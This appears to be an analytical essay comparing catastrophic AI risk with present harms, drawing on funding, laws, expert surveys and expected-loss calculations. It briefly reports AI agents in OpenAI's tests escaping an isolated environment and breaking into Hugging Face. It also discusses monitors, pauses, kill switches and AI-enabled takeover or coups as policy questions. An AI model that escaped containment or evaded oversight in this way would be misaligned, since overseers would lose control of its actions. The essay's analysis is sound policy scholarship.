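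In November 2023, ten American foundations announced they would give more than $200 million to efforts focused on present harms. In October 2025, a group of ten that included the Ford and MacArthur foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme.

However, these foundations already cared about such harms, and they may have been preparing the August 2023 grants before the warnings began. A better test would look at donors who were undecided. Open Philanthropy, the best-known funder of work on AI catastrophe, also funds global health and pandemic preparedness. If it had never heard of AI takeover, it might well have spent the money on malaria rather than on audits of sentencing software. In that case, research on catastrophe takes money from global health rather than from work on biased algorithms.

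Nobody seems to have published a count of grants for 2025 and 2026 that separates work on catastrophic risks from work on present-day harms. The supply of researchers may matter more than the grants, because a computer scientist who spends five years studying AI takeover can't spend those years studying discrimination by AI systems.

### What legislators did with their time

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the first large American measure after the warnings, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. The Bletchley summit a few days later was more lopsided. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and equality together. The British organisers said that other national and international processes were better suited to present harms. That is a fair reason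 for a summit to focus on global dangers, provided that the other processes do address present harms.

The clearest support for the critics comes from official bodies that have stopped covering present harms but continue to cover catastrophic risks. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped present harms when it narrowed its scope in 2026. A year earlier, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Neither decision proves that anyone neglected bias as a result, since other bodies could take it up, but both are what we would expect if the critics are right.

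Recent American legislation is evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present-day harms. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, and very few of them concern catastrophic risk. That September, California's governor signed a law that requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and two weeks later he signed another that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In May 2025, Congress outlawed publishing intimate deepfakes without consent, while its bills on frontier AI are still pending. The White House's framework of March 2026 also concentrates on present concerns.

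Counting only the laws that passed leaves out the time legislators spent on bills that failed. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk, reports the complaint that proposals like the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024 have steered the American debate towards speculative threats. It also notes that the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction in a 2023 speech. But the AI Act that the European Union adopted the following year mostly covers present uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

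Some of the political evidence that Bareis and colleagues offer is weak. They write that JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. This is hard to reconcile with Vance's 2025 Paris speech, which put opportunity ahead of safety.

### Blame, and who gains from the warnings

The claim about blame has the least data behind it, but it describes a real temptation. People who talk about AI as a creature that might turn on its makers may focus on what it will do next and overlook what the company behind it has already done. The review of anthropomorphism warns that such language can lead institutions to overstate how independent AI systems are and to obscure the human decisions behind them. It adds that researchers have not yet established what part such language plays in any distraction.

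Grossman cites Israeli officers who testified that they felt morally absolved when they killed civilians because AI had selected the targets. This is disturbing evidence that people shift blame onto software, but it doesn't show that talk of catastrophe leads them to do so. An officer can blame a targeting program without ever having thought about superintelligence.

The critics' sharpest accusation is that warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies. Bender thinks hype about AI attracts investors. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". Warnings that AI could end the world may also attract investors, because they imply that the technology is very powerful.

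Others think the aim is to appear responsible. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. A writer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute dismissed such announcements as a way to "manufacture public trust". The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, thinks it naive to let a single remark by an executive preparing a stock market listing dominate public debate everywhere. She advises people to ask who stands to benefit from a prediction. This good advice applies equally to reassuring predictions. Nick Clegg warned against futuristic speculation while he was an executive at Meta, which had reasons to dislike rules for advanced models.

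The accusation is also hard to apply to the many people who warn of catastrophe without selling AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton. Swoboda and colleagues consider such warnings a risky strategy even for executives, because a frightened public is likely to demand regulation now.

A stronger version of the critics' argument is that companies like alarm as long as it leads to promises instead of laws. Hanna and Bender point out that the alarm of 2023 led to "toothless voluntary commitments" at the White House. The alarm of September 2026 led to a voluntary accord within weeks. How companies respond to a binding bill is more informative than what they say in interviews. When California debated its bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic wrote, after the bill was amended, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The opposition of three of these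 four companies contradicts the idea that companies welcome laws on catastrophic risk, but it is compatible with a preference for promises.

### The reverse charge

Some people who fear extinction think that attention to present-day harms distracts from the larger danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that smaller modern issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Others blame campaigns against bias and offensive speech for making "safety" a suspect word in Washington, so that officials stop listening before anyone can explain the danger of losing control of AI. The British institute's new name fits this account and the critics' account about equally well.

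Another argument for putting catastrophe first is that halting the development of more powerful AI would also prevent some of the harms that worry the critics, or at least allow more time to deal with them. Fixing those harms may not prevent catastrophe, since a developer who removes bias from a model may go on to build a more dangerous one, with a better reputation. But the argument holds only if a halt is achievable. If it isn't, campaigners who hold out for one may get neither the halt nor the smaller fixes.

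There is no better evidence for the opposite claim, that talk of present-day harms distracts from catastrophic risks. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate risks, so their data could show whether such headlines reduce concern about extinction. But the regressions in their article cover only the headlines about existential risk.

Both charges take for granted which danger is less serious. Moving some attention to the danger that AI will kill everyone is sensible, not a distraction, if the chance is one in ten, but even a little attention is too much if the chance is practically zero. Two people who disagree about the probability could therefore accept all the same figures on grants and laws and still disagree about whether anyone has been distracted.

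A third group thinks the two worries support each other. In *Nature and the Machines*, Huw Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the editorial that people can worry about two things at once. Brauner and Chan (2023) go further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction. Narayanan's observation about the two camps is the best evidence for this view so far, because he had expected the opposite.

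Trippenbach and colleagues want to use concern about jobs and children to build public demand for measures against AI risks in general. This could work, but a parent who signs a petition because a chatbot may have contributed to a teenager's death probably wants safer chatbots. If the campaign then uses its influence to seek limits on superintelligence and leaves the chatbots as they are, the parent would have good reason to call that a distraction.

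## How to weigh an uncertain catastrophe against a certain harm

Even if people agree on how likely a catastrophe is, they need a way to compare it with harm that is already happening. The usual method is to calculate expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing £1,000, for example, is an expected loss of £100.

### The size of a problem and what effort buys

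If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 80 million deaths. If AI already kills 100,000 people a year and continues to for 20 years, the total is 2 million deaths. Both sets of numbers are invented, and the second is far above anything researchers have documented. Even with that exaggeration, the expected death toll from the catastrophe is 40 times as large.

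No government can remove either problem completely. It can only fund programmes that make one of them somewhat smaller, so 40 times as many expected deaths from the catastrophe doesn't necessarily warrant 40 times the spending. A programme that cuts the present harm by a fifth saves 400,000 lives. To match that in expected lives saved, a programme against the catastrophe that costs the same would have to lower its probability by 400,000 divided by 8 billion, or 0.005 percentage points, from 1% to 0.995%.

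The second comparison should guide the decision because it shows what the money would change. If nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe, spending money on the problem saves no one, however large the problem is. But if someone finds an affordable way to remove a tenth of the risk, that would save 8 million expected lives, 20 times as many as the programme against the present harm.

The probability still matters, because it limits how much any programme could achieve.

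| Probability of extinction | Share of the risk a programme must remove to save 400,000 expected lives |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.001% | Impossible, since removing all of it saves only 80,000 |

A requirement of 0.5% is small, but that isn't evidence that anyone can meet it. If deaths from a present harm fell by a fifth, statistics would show it, but nobody could observe a fall in risk from 1% to 0.995%. Anyone who claims to have caused such a fall is relying entirely on an argument.

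### Where the probabilities come from

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so every estimate of their likelihood is somebody's judgement. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the best-known set of these judgements, which the research group collected by surveying AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One question asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

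In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts did not publish the latest round, from December 2024, until September 2026. The median in that round was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio.

The doubling of the median exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. The mean rose by about two points. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, already gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

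The spread is more important than either average. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the latest round answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A reader who doesn't know which researcher to believe might reasonably use the mean, but a minority with very high answers pulls it up.

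The answers also can't go straight into the calculation above, because they combine extinction with disempowerment, which everyone might survive. Multiplying them by 8 billion deaths is therefore a mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that even a disaster that killed billions would fall short of extinction unless something also killed the survivors. It also says that a probability means little without a time span, and the question above doesn't give one.

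Even specialists blur these differences. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, describes Dario Amodei's 25% estimate as the chance of human extinction, although he didn't specify extinction.

The wording of a survey question can change the answers a great deal. In the latest round of the survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked instead when machines could do every occupation, the date was 2098.

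Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the 2023 survey framed its questions. AI Impacts replies that different versions of the extinction question all produced medians of 5% or 10%, and that half the respondents answered a question about everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction.

The results may also be skewed by who chose to answer. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round responded, and Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Self-selection can have a large effect. People at a Harvard event on existential risk gave a median of around 50% on nearly the same question. AI Impacts has a fairly good defence, because its invitation didn't mention risk, and in 2023 the researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. It is therefore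 unlikely that people already worried about AI produced the result, but many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question.

It is unclear how literally the researchers meant their numbers. In the latest round, 83% said the easier spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% said so about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% of the researchers in another survey named existential risk as their main worry. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance might still worry more about misinformation if they expect extinction only in the distant future. Otherwise, some respondents seem not to quite believe their own estimate.

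The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts to estimate the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. In the round of May and June 2026, the median estimate was 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate estimates for slow and rapid progress in AI.

| Median expert's forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
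|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progresses rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A disaster that only just met this definition would kill about 800 million people, so a 2% chance of it is at least 16 million expected deaths. But these are medians, which hide how far the experts disagree. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

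The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun asking AI models for forecasts. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median of 6% by 2050 across four models, three times the human experts' figure. Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July. But a benchmark can score only questions whose answers are known, so a good result is weak evidence that a model can predict an unprecedented disaster decades away.

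Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that people who can't keep all the strands of the question in their heads make up a number instead. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no validated model or method supports these estimates, and that putting a number on an intuition makes it look more rigorous than it is. A government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to explain why, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not enough of an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

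AI Impacts concedes that the answers are rough estimates but argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that decides not to regulate is also relying on a guess about the future. The surveys are good evidence that many informed people don't consider the danger negligible, which justifies investigating it, but they are much too imprecise to settle how to divide a budget.

### Price's principle and Pascal's mugging

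*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Applying this rule doesn't require exact probabilities. Emergency departments follow it when they examine many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack would be much worse than doing an unnecessary test. For the same reason, Price thinks that people who dismiss existential risk from AI should have to meet a higher standard of proof than people who ask others to take it seriously.

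Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests looking at commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He calls that rate a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept.

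It is hard to know what would count as a flight. If each new leading model counted as one, and companies released 1,000 of them this century, the total risk would be about 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. The experts' median estimate of 5% by 2100 is 500 times that.

The principle has an awkward consequence if people apply it as a formula. A 1 in 100 chance of losing seven astronauts is an expected loss of 0.07 deaths. With 8 billion lives at stake, a risk of about 1 in 114 billion gives the same expected loss. Nobody can tell a risk that small from zero, and almost any new technology might carry one.

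Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks you for money that would otherwise save one life, and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion lives in another world. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. The expected benefit is still 1,000 lives, so you should pay if you want to maximize expected lives saved. If you hesitate, he can raise the expected benefit by promising to save more lives.

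Price accepts that this is a reasonable objection to his principle. He answers that people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, which rules out the stranger, and that the probabilities researchers give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He adds that the engineers who warned about *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, so a lack of good statistics is normal when people judge a new danger.

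This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the danger is too unlikely to discuss, but it helps less with a decision about a particular project. Even if the risk is 10%, one researcher's work might lower that probability by only one in a billion. That would save eight lives in expectation, and it resembles the mugger's offer. However, small contributions can add up, as votes do in an election, whereas paying the mugger a thousand times achieves nothing. They add up only if the whole effort works, which has to be shown separately.

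### What a count of deaths leaves out

A dystopia might kill nobody, but its harm can still be converted into an equivalent number of deaths. Suppose a permanent dictatorship rules 8 billion people, and each year of life under it is worth 80% of a year in freedom. The loss is then equivalent to 1.6 billion years of free life annually. If each death takes away 50 such years, that equals 32 million deaths a year. Valuing life under the regime at 95% of a free life would reduce the figure by a factor of four, to 8 million, and no measurement can show which value is right.

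A count of deaths also misses most present-day harms. Dutch parents ruined by false fraud accusations mostly survived, as did old people refused care they needed. Anyone who counts only deaths will underrate both dystopia and the ordinary injustices that AI contributes to.

Another omission is whether people can undo a loss. Suppose two harms each take a million years of healthy life from a society annually, so they look identical in a single year's figures. Parliament ends the first after ten years, when the total loss is 10 million years. Nobody can end the second, so the loss reaches 100 million years after a century and keeps growing.

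In practice, nobody can be sure that a loss is permanent. If the second harm has a 1% chance of ending each year, it will last about 100 years on average and be ten times as bad as the first. If the yearly chance is 10%, it will last about ten years and be no worse. Much of the argument about stable totalitarianism is therefore about this yearly chance, which nobody has been able to estimate well. People can also learn from a reversible harm and use what they learn to put things right.

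For individuals, present harms can be as irreversible as any catastrophe. Compensation doesn't bring back the children killed in Minab. An existential catastrophe differs because society can't recover either.

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with 8 billion births per century, 80 trillion people would never live. If they are counted, a programme needs to lower the risk by only 0.0000005 percentage points to match the 400,000 lives in the first example. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to count them, and some hold that a person who never exists has lost nothing. That view weakens the case for preventing extinction, though 8 billion living people would still die. It does much less to weaken the case for preventing dystopia, because the people born into one would exist and suffer under it.

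Finally, the total amount of harm doesn't show who bears it. An extinction would kill rich and poor alike, but the Dutch risk model rated people as higher risk for not being citizens. The people harmed by a careless system today are often not the ones who profit from it, and many would consider that a reason to give their losses extra weight.

### The case for putting present harms first

The moral argument for helping present victims is that each person can demand a justification of their own. Suppose the 2 million deaths in the first example all occur in a group of 10 million people. Each of them has a 20% chance of dying, and the programme would cut that by four percentage points, to 16%. The equally effective programme against extinction would cut the risk to everyone on Earth by 0.005 points. Both save 400,000 expected lives, but each person in the first group has 800 times as much at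 stake as anyone has in the second programme. Someone who compares individual claims instead of adding them up will help the first group.

These claims are stronger against whoever caused the harm. The Dutch government owed its victims compensation because it had wronged them, and it could not have justified refusing on the ground that the money would do more good funding research on AI takeover.

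The practical argument is that feedback makes effort more effective. Suppose an agency has a ten-year budget and two possible remedies, only one of which works. If it can see the results after a year, it splits the money for that year and then spends the rest on the remedy that works, which gives it 9.5 years of useful effort. If it never sees any results, it keeps splitting the money and gets only five. People who work on a catastrophe that has never happened may get no such feedback, and might even make matters worse without noticing.

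Speculative estimates are also easy to change. If a campaigner raises a probability from 1% to 3%, the expected loss triples, and there are no data to refute him. Carlsmith, who is unusually open about this, said his own estimate moved with his mood. By contrast, an insurer's refusal rate is on record.

The philosopher David Thorstad has gone furthest in attacking these estimates. He argues on his blog that prominent writers have exaggerated several existential risks, including the risk from AI, and that their evidence doesn't support their figures. Swoboda and colleagues also count him among the critics who think that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms.

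The 2023 paper *High Risk, Low Reward* argues that a high estimate of the danger makes it less valuable to prevent. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century. The number of centuries it can expect to survive is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 4. Removing this century's risk completely changes the sum to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, or 5, a gain of one century. If the risk is only 1% per century, the two totals are 99 and 100, and the gain is again one century. The trillions of future people never enter the calculation, because humanity would probably die out in some later century anyway.

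### Replies from those who worry about catastrophe

The usual reply to Thorstad's argument is that the present may be unusually dangerous. If the risk of extinction is 20% this century but only 0.1% in each later one, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 centuries, including this one, if it survives this century. Removing the 20% risk then adds about 200 centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect such a steep and lasting fall in risk. But his argument is about the distant future and does not reduce the danger to people alive today, who account for all 80 million expected deaths in the first example.

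This also weakens the contrast between present victims and hypothetical ones. If an AI catastrophe comes in 2045, most of the people it kills will be people already alive today. They can't be named in advance, but neither can most of the people whom a better benefits system would save from false accusation next year. This reply doesn't defeat the argument from individual claims, because each person's risk is still small. But applied strictly, that argument would also favour saving one person from certain death over giving a million people a vaccine that prevents ten deaths among them, and few health ministers would accept that.

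Some work against catastrophe does produce feedback. Engineers can test whether an isolated environment holds an AI agent, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that one did not. Smaller disasters may provide more feedback. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. But nobody can try again after an extinction, so waiting for clear results before acting can't be the rule for every danger. In the example of the two remedies, feedback nearly doubled the useful effort, but a programme against catastrophe could overcome that advantage by being a few times more effective in other ways.

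The objection that estimates are easy to manipulate also applies to low ones, which a company that wants to avoid regulation has good reason to prefer. One defence is to ask how much the decision depends on the number. A commenter on Hanania's essay thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to reduce the chance by several orders of magnitude. That is the right aim in either case, but a government deciding whether to give up a profitable technology would still want to know which figure was closer to the truth.

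Another commenter there pointed out a problem with using low forecasts to argue against rules, which is that some forecasters may expect little harm because they expect governments to step in. In the institute's survey, for example, some forecasters thought that warning events would lead to protective measures before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. A legislator who votes against those measures because the forecast is low has misread it, since the forecast partly depends on the measures being adopted.

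## Measures that reduce one danger and increase another

People who agree on how much each danger matters can still disagree about what to do, because a measure that reduces one danger may increase another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes the main conflict as control versus distribution. Control restricts who has powerful AI, for example by limiting the best models to governments and trusted companies. Distribution gives many people access to AI and requires governments and laboratories to disclose how they use it.

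Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations makes it harder for a rogue group to get help with a weapon, but easier for one of those organisations to dominate everyone else. Suppose each organisation with a certain model has a 0.1% chance per year of letting someone use it in a catastrophic attack. With ten such organisations, the yearly risk is about 1%, and with 1,000 it is about 63%. But a coup is easier to attempt against nine rivals than against 999. Nobody knows the actual probabilities needed to choose a compromise.

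Boaz Barak rejects both extremes and wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also finds that neither arrangement is automatically safe, because much depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold the powerful to account.

### Open models, a pause and monitoring

An open model is one that its developer publishes, so anyone can run it privately and try to remove its safeguards. In a verified pause, developers stop some kinds of AI work and outsiders check that they have stopped. Monitoring means recording what people ask AI to do and looking for dangerous requests. The effects in the table are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

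| Danger | Restricting open models | Verified pause in training | Monitoring AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Does little about models inside laboratories | Reduces it if safety research catches up | Reduces it if monitors catch misbehaving agents |
| AI-enabled coup | Increases it, because fewer rivals can resist | Delays it, but may entrench today's leading companies | Reduces it only if it covers officials and executives |
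| Stable totalitarianism | Increases it, because dissidents need services that a state can watch | Increases it if inspection grows into general surveillance | Increases it if the state can read the records |
| Attack by a rogue group | Reduces it for a time | Prevents new capabilities but leaves current models in use | Reduces it, except where attackers run open models |
| Gradual disempowerment | Has little effect | Buys time, but current models can still replace people | Has little effect |
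| Accumulative risk | Hinders some criminals but makes institutions depend on fewer suppliers | Slows new harms and leaves existing ones | Catches some fraud and cyberattacks |
| Deskilling | Has little effect | Leaves today's products in use | Has little effect |
| Social distortion | Removes some tools for forgery but not flattering chatbots | Leaves today's products in use | May identify users in danger, at a cost to their privacy |

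Restricting open models would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were running in OpenAI's own tests. Barak worries that if the public loses access to the best AI, developers will still use it for national security and to train its successors. He considers these the most sensitive uses, and outsiders are less likely to notice a failure in a closed environment.

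He would rather make attackers fear detection. A North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the worst it could do was refuse, but would be more cautious if the attempt could expose his whole plan. With a capable enough open model, though, the officer can work on his own computers, where no company sees his questions. A government that relies on monitoring therefore has a reason to restrict open models too, which moves it further towards control.

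Monitoring also conflicts with privacy, which Barak calls one of the strongest defences against totalitarianism. Some AI companies agree to keep none of a customer's data, and he thinks this could be a problem once AI can create powerful weapons. He proposes that only AI monitors should read the data, with clear rules about what they can report and strict limits on how long the data is kept. This would protect users from prying employees more than from a government that can order the company to change the rules, since a monitor that detects bomb-makers could also detect strike organisers.

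A pause in AI development could mean anything from training no new models to shutting down existing ones. Barak thinks the best reason for a pause is to let safety research catch up. He is less sure that societies would use the time to adapt, because governments reacted quickly to Covid-19 but slowly to climate change. Companies might also compete harder for customers during a pause in training, which could speed up the spread of existing products and the harm they do.

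Verification is difficult because research on safety can look much like research on capability, and a developer might disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model. Closing such loopholes requires more intrusive inspection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) examines checks that rely on AI chips. Designers could combine these checks with protections against government misuse. The paper warns, however, that even a well-behaved central monitoring agency would attract attackers. They might steal sensitive information or use the agency's enforcement powers to disrupt legitimate work.

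A pause might also freeze the ranking of AI companies, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. Barak still wants a verified pause to remain an option. He points to *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which includes complete transparency about research and wide access to AI, so a pause doesn't have to favour control in every respect.

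### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The conflict would be most severe if almost anyone could destroy a city. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that people had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

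The danger comes from three features of today's world, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition":

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

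Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could and can't be deterred. In a world of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people. If each tried to destroy a city and police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would still succeed. Censorship would only delay them, because other scientists would rediscover the method, and materials as common as glass and metal can't be eliminated. Even halving the number of these people might cut the risk by only 5–10%, since a few could be enough to cause the destruction.

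He concludes that a general solution would require states to watch people closely enough to intercept almost anyone preparing mass destruction. It would also require global governance strong enough to make every state do this, because one country without such policing could endanger all the others. That governance would also have to stop states from attacking each other with any new weapon that gave an advantage to whoever struck first.

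In Bostrom's illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

The obvious objection is that this remedy is itself the surveillance dystopia. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns, but cameras that can recognise bombs could also be used to find banned leaflets. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that better surveillance will help catch bioterrorists and coup plotters, but will also help people who already hold power to entrench themselves.

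Waiting until the danger is clear might not work, because the world could have only hours to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. This would protect privacy for as long as those in charge wanted it to, but a later ruler would inherit the whole system.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a technology of this kind appears this century, and universal surveillance would prevent 80% of the resulting disasters. Surveillance would then reduce the risk of disaster by four percentage points. If it also created more than a 4% chance of permanent tyranny, and tyranny were as bad as the disaster, it would do more harm than good. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, but a world that had built universal surveillance would presumably face a higher risk.

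Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. He doesn't say that the benefits of surveillance outweigh its drawbacks. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticised him as if he had offered a plan. When a reader objected, its author admitted that some of the language was sloppy but maintained that even Bostrom's narrower claim was wrong.

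Other critics question the premises. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue regardless. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

If dangerous technologies continue to require something scarce, governments can monitor that and leave most people alone. Bostrom himself suggests background checks in some biological laboratories, and a few closely monitored suppliers of synthetic DNA instead of DNA-making machines that anyone can buy. Such measures offer only partial protection, but they would involve far fewer people than the panopticon. The case for watching everybody becomes strong only if a weapon of mass destruction can be made without anything that police could track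 more narrowly.

### What current laws cover

Some measures may serve both people worried about present-day harms and those worried about catastrophe. Independent audits, incident reports and liability make AI companies accountable to outsiders without restricting who may use AI, and limits on government use do the same for officials. Laws in force or about to take effect in December 2026 cover the two kinds of harm unevenly.

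| Law | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Intimate forgeries, unmarked AI content, some police surveillance and systemic risks from the most capable models | Military and national security uses, lost skills and, until December 2027, most duties for systems used in hiring, credit and benefits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disasters that an advanced model could cause in a single incident | Most harm to individuals, slow harms and government misuse |
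| California's 2026 laws | The quality of AI audits and lawsuits over harm caused by models | Companies that choose not to have an audit, and government misuse |

The EU Act covers the widest range. It restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, which can include a single death or a breach of fundamental rights law. But an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for many high-risk systems. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The sensitive uses include decisions about public benefits, so the duties most relevant to preventing another Dutch benefits scandal are a year away.

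The same amendments also protect against a present-day harm. Since 2 December, the Act has banned AI systems for making realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans selling general image generators that foreseeably produce such material without major modification and lack adequate safeguards. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Developers of open models may find the safeguards test harder to meet if users can easily remove the protections, so the ban can also favour models that stay under their developers' control.

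Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, large developers of advanced models must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger (Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*). From 2028, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher penalty is less than 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company that must have an audit.

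The Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. An insurer's software could wrongly deny care to 10,000 people one at a time without meeting that definition, and a bloodless coup might not meet it either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law reserves AI regulation to the state. A law aimed at catastrophe might therefore stop a city from making its own rules for landlords' screening software.

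California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws on auditors that the governor signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029 and bars them from reviewing their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a group of auditors with government credentials. Neither law requires companies to be audited. But the laws cover audits of compliance with any state law on AI, so the same profession could check both a company's precautions against catastrophe and its treatment of individuals.

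If someone sues over harm from a model, SB 813 makes an audit relevant to the case but not decisive. This gives companies a reason to be audited, though a superficial audit might also help a careless company in court. Liability works better for a teenager's death than for a global disaster. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is $10 billion because it can lose no more than its own value. After a coup, there might be no independent court to hear the case.

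An executive order of 18 September called for recommendations by 16 November on placing auditors inside AI companies, reporting more loss-of-control events and creating a government-verified "kill switch". A kill switch could help if an AI escaped control, but officials who could use it freely could also cut off a newspaper that relied on the same model.

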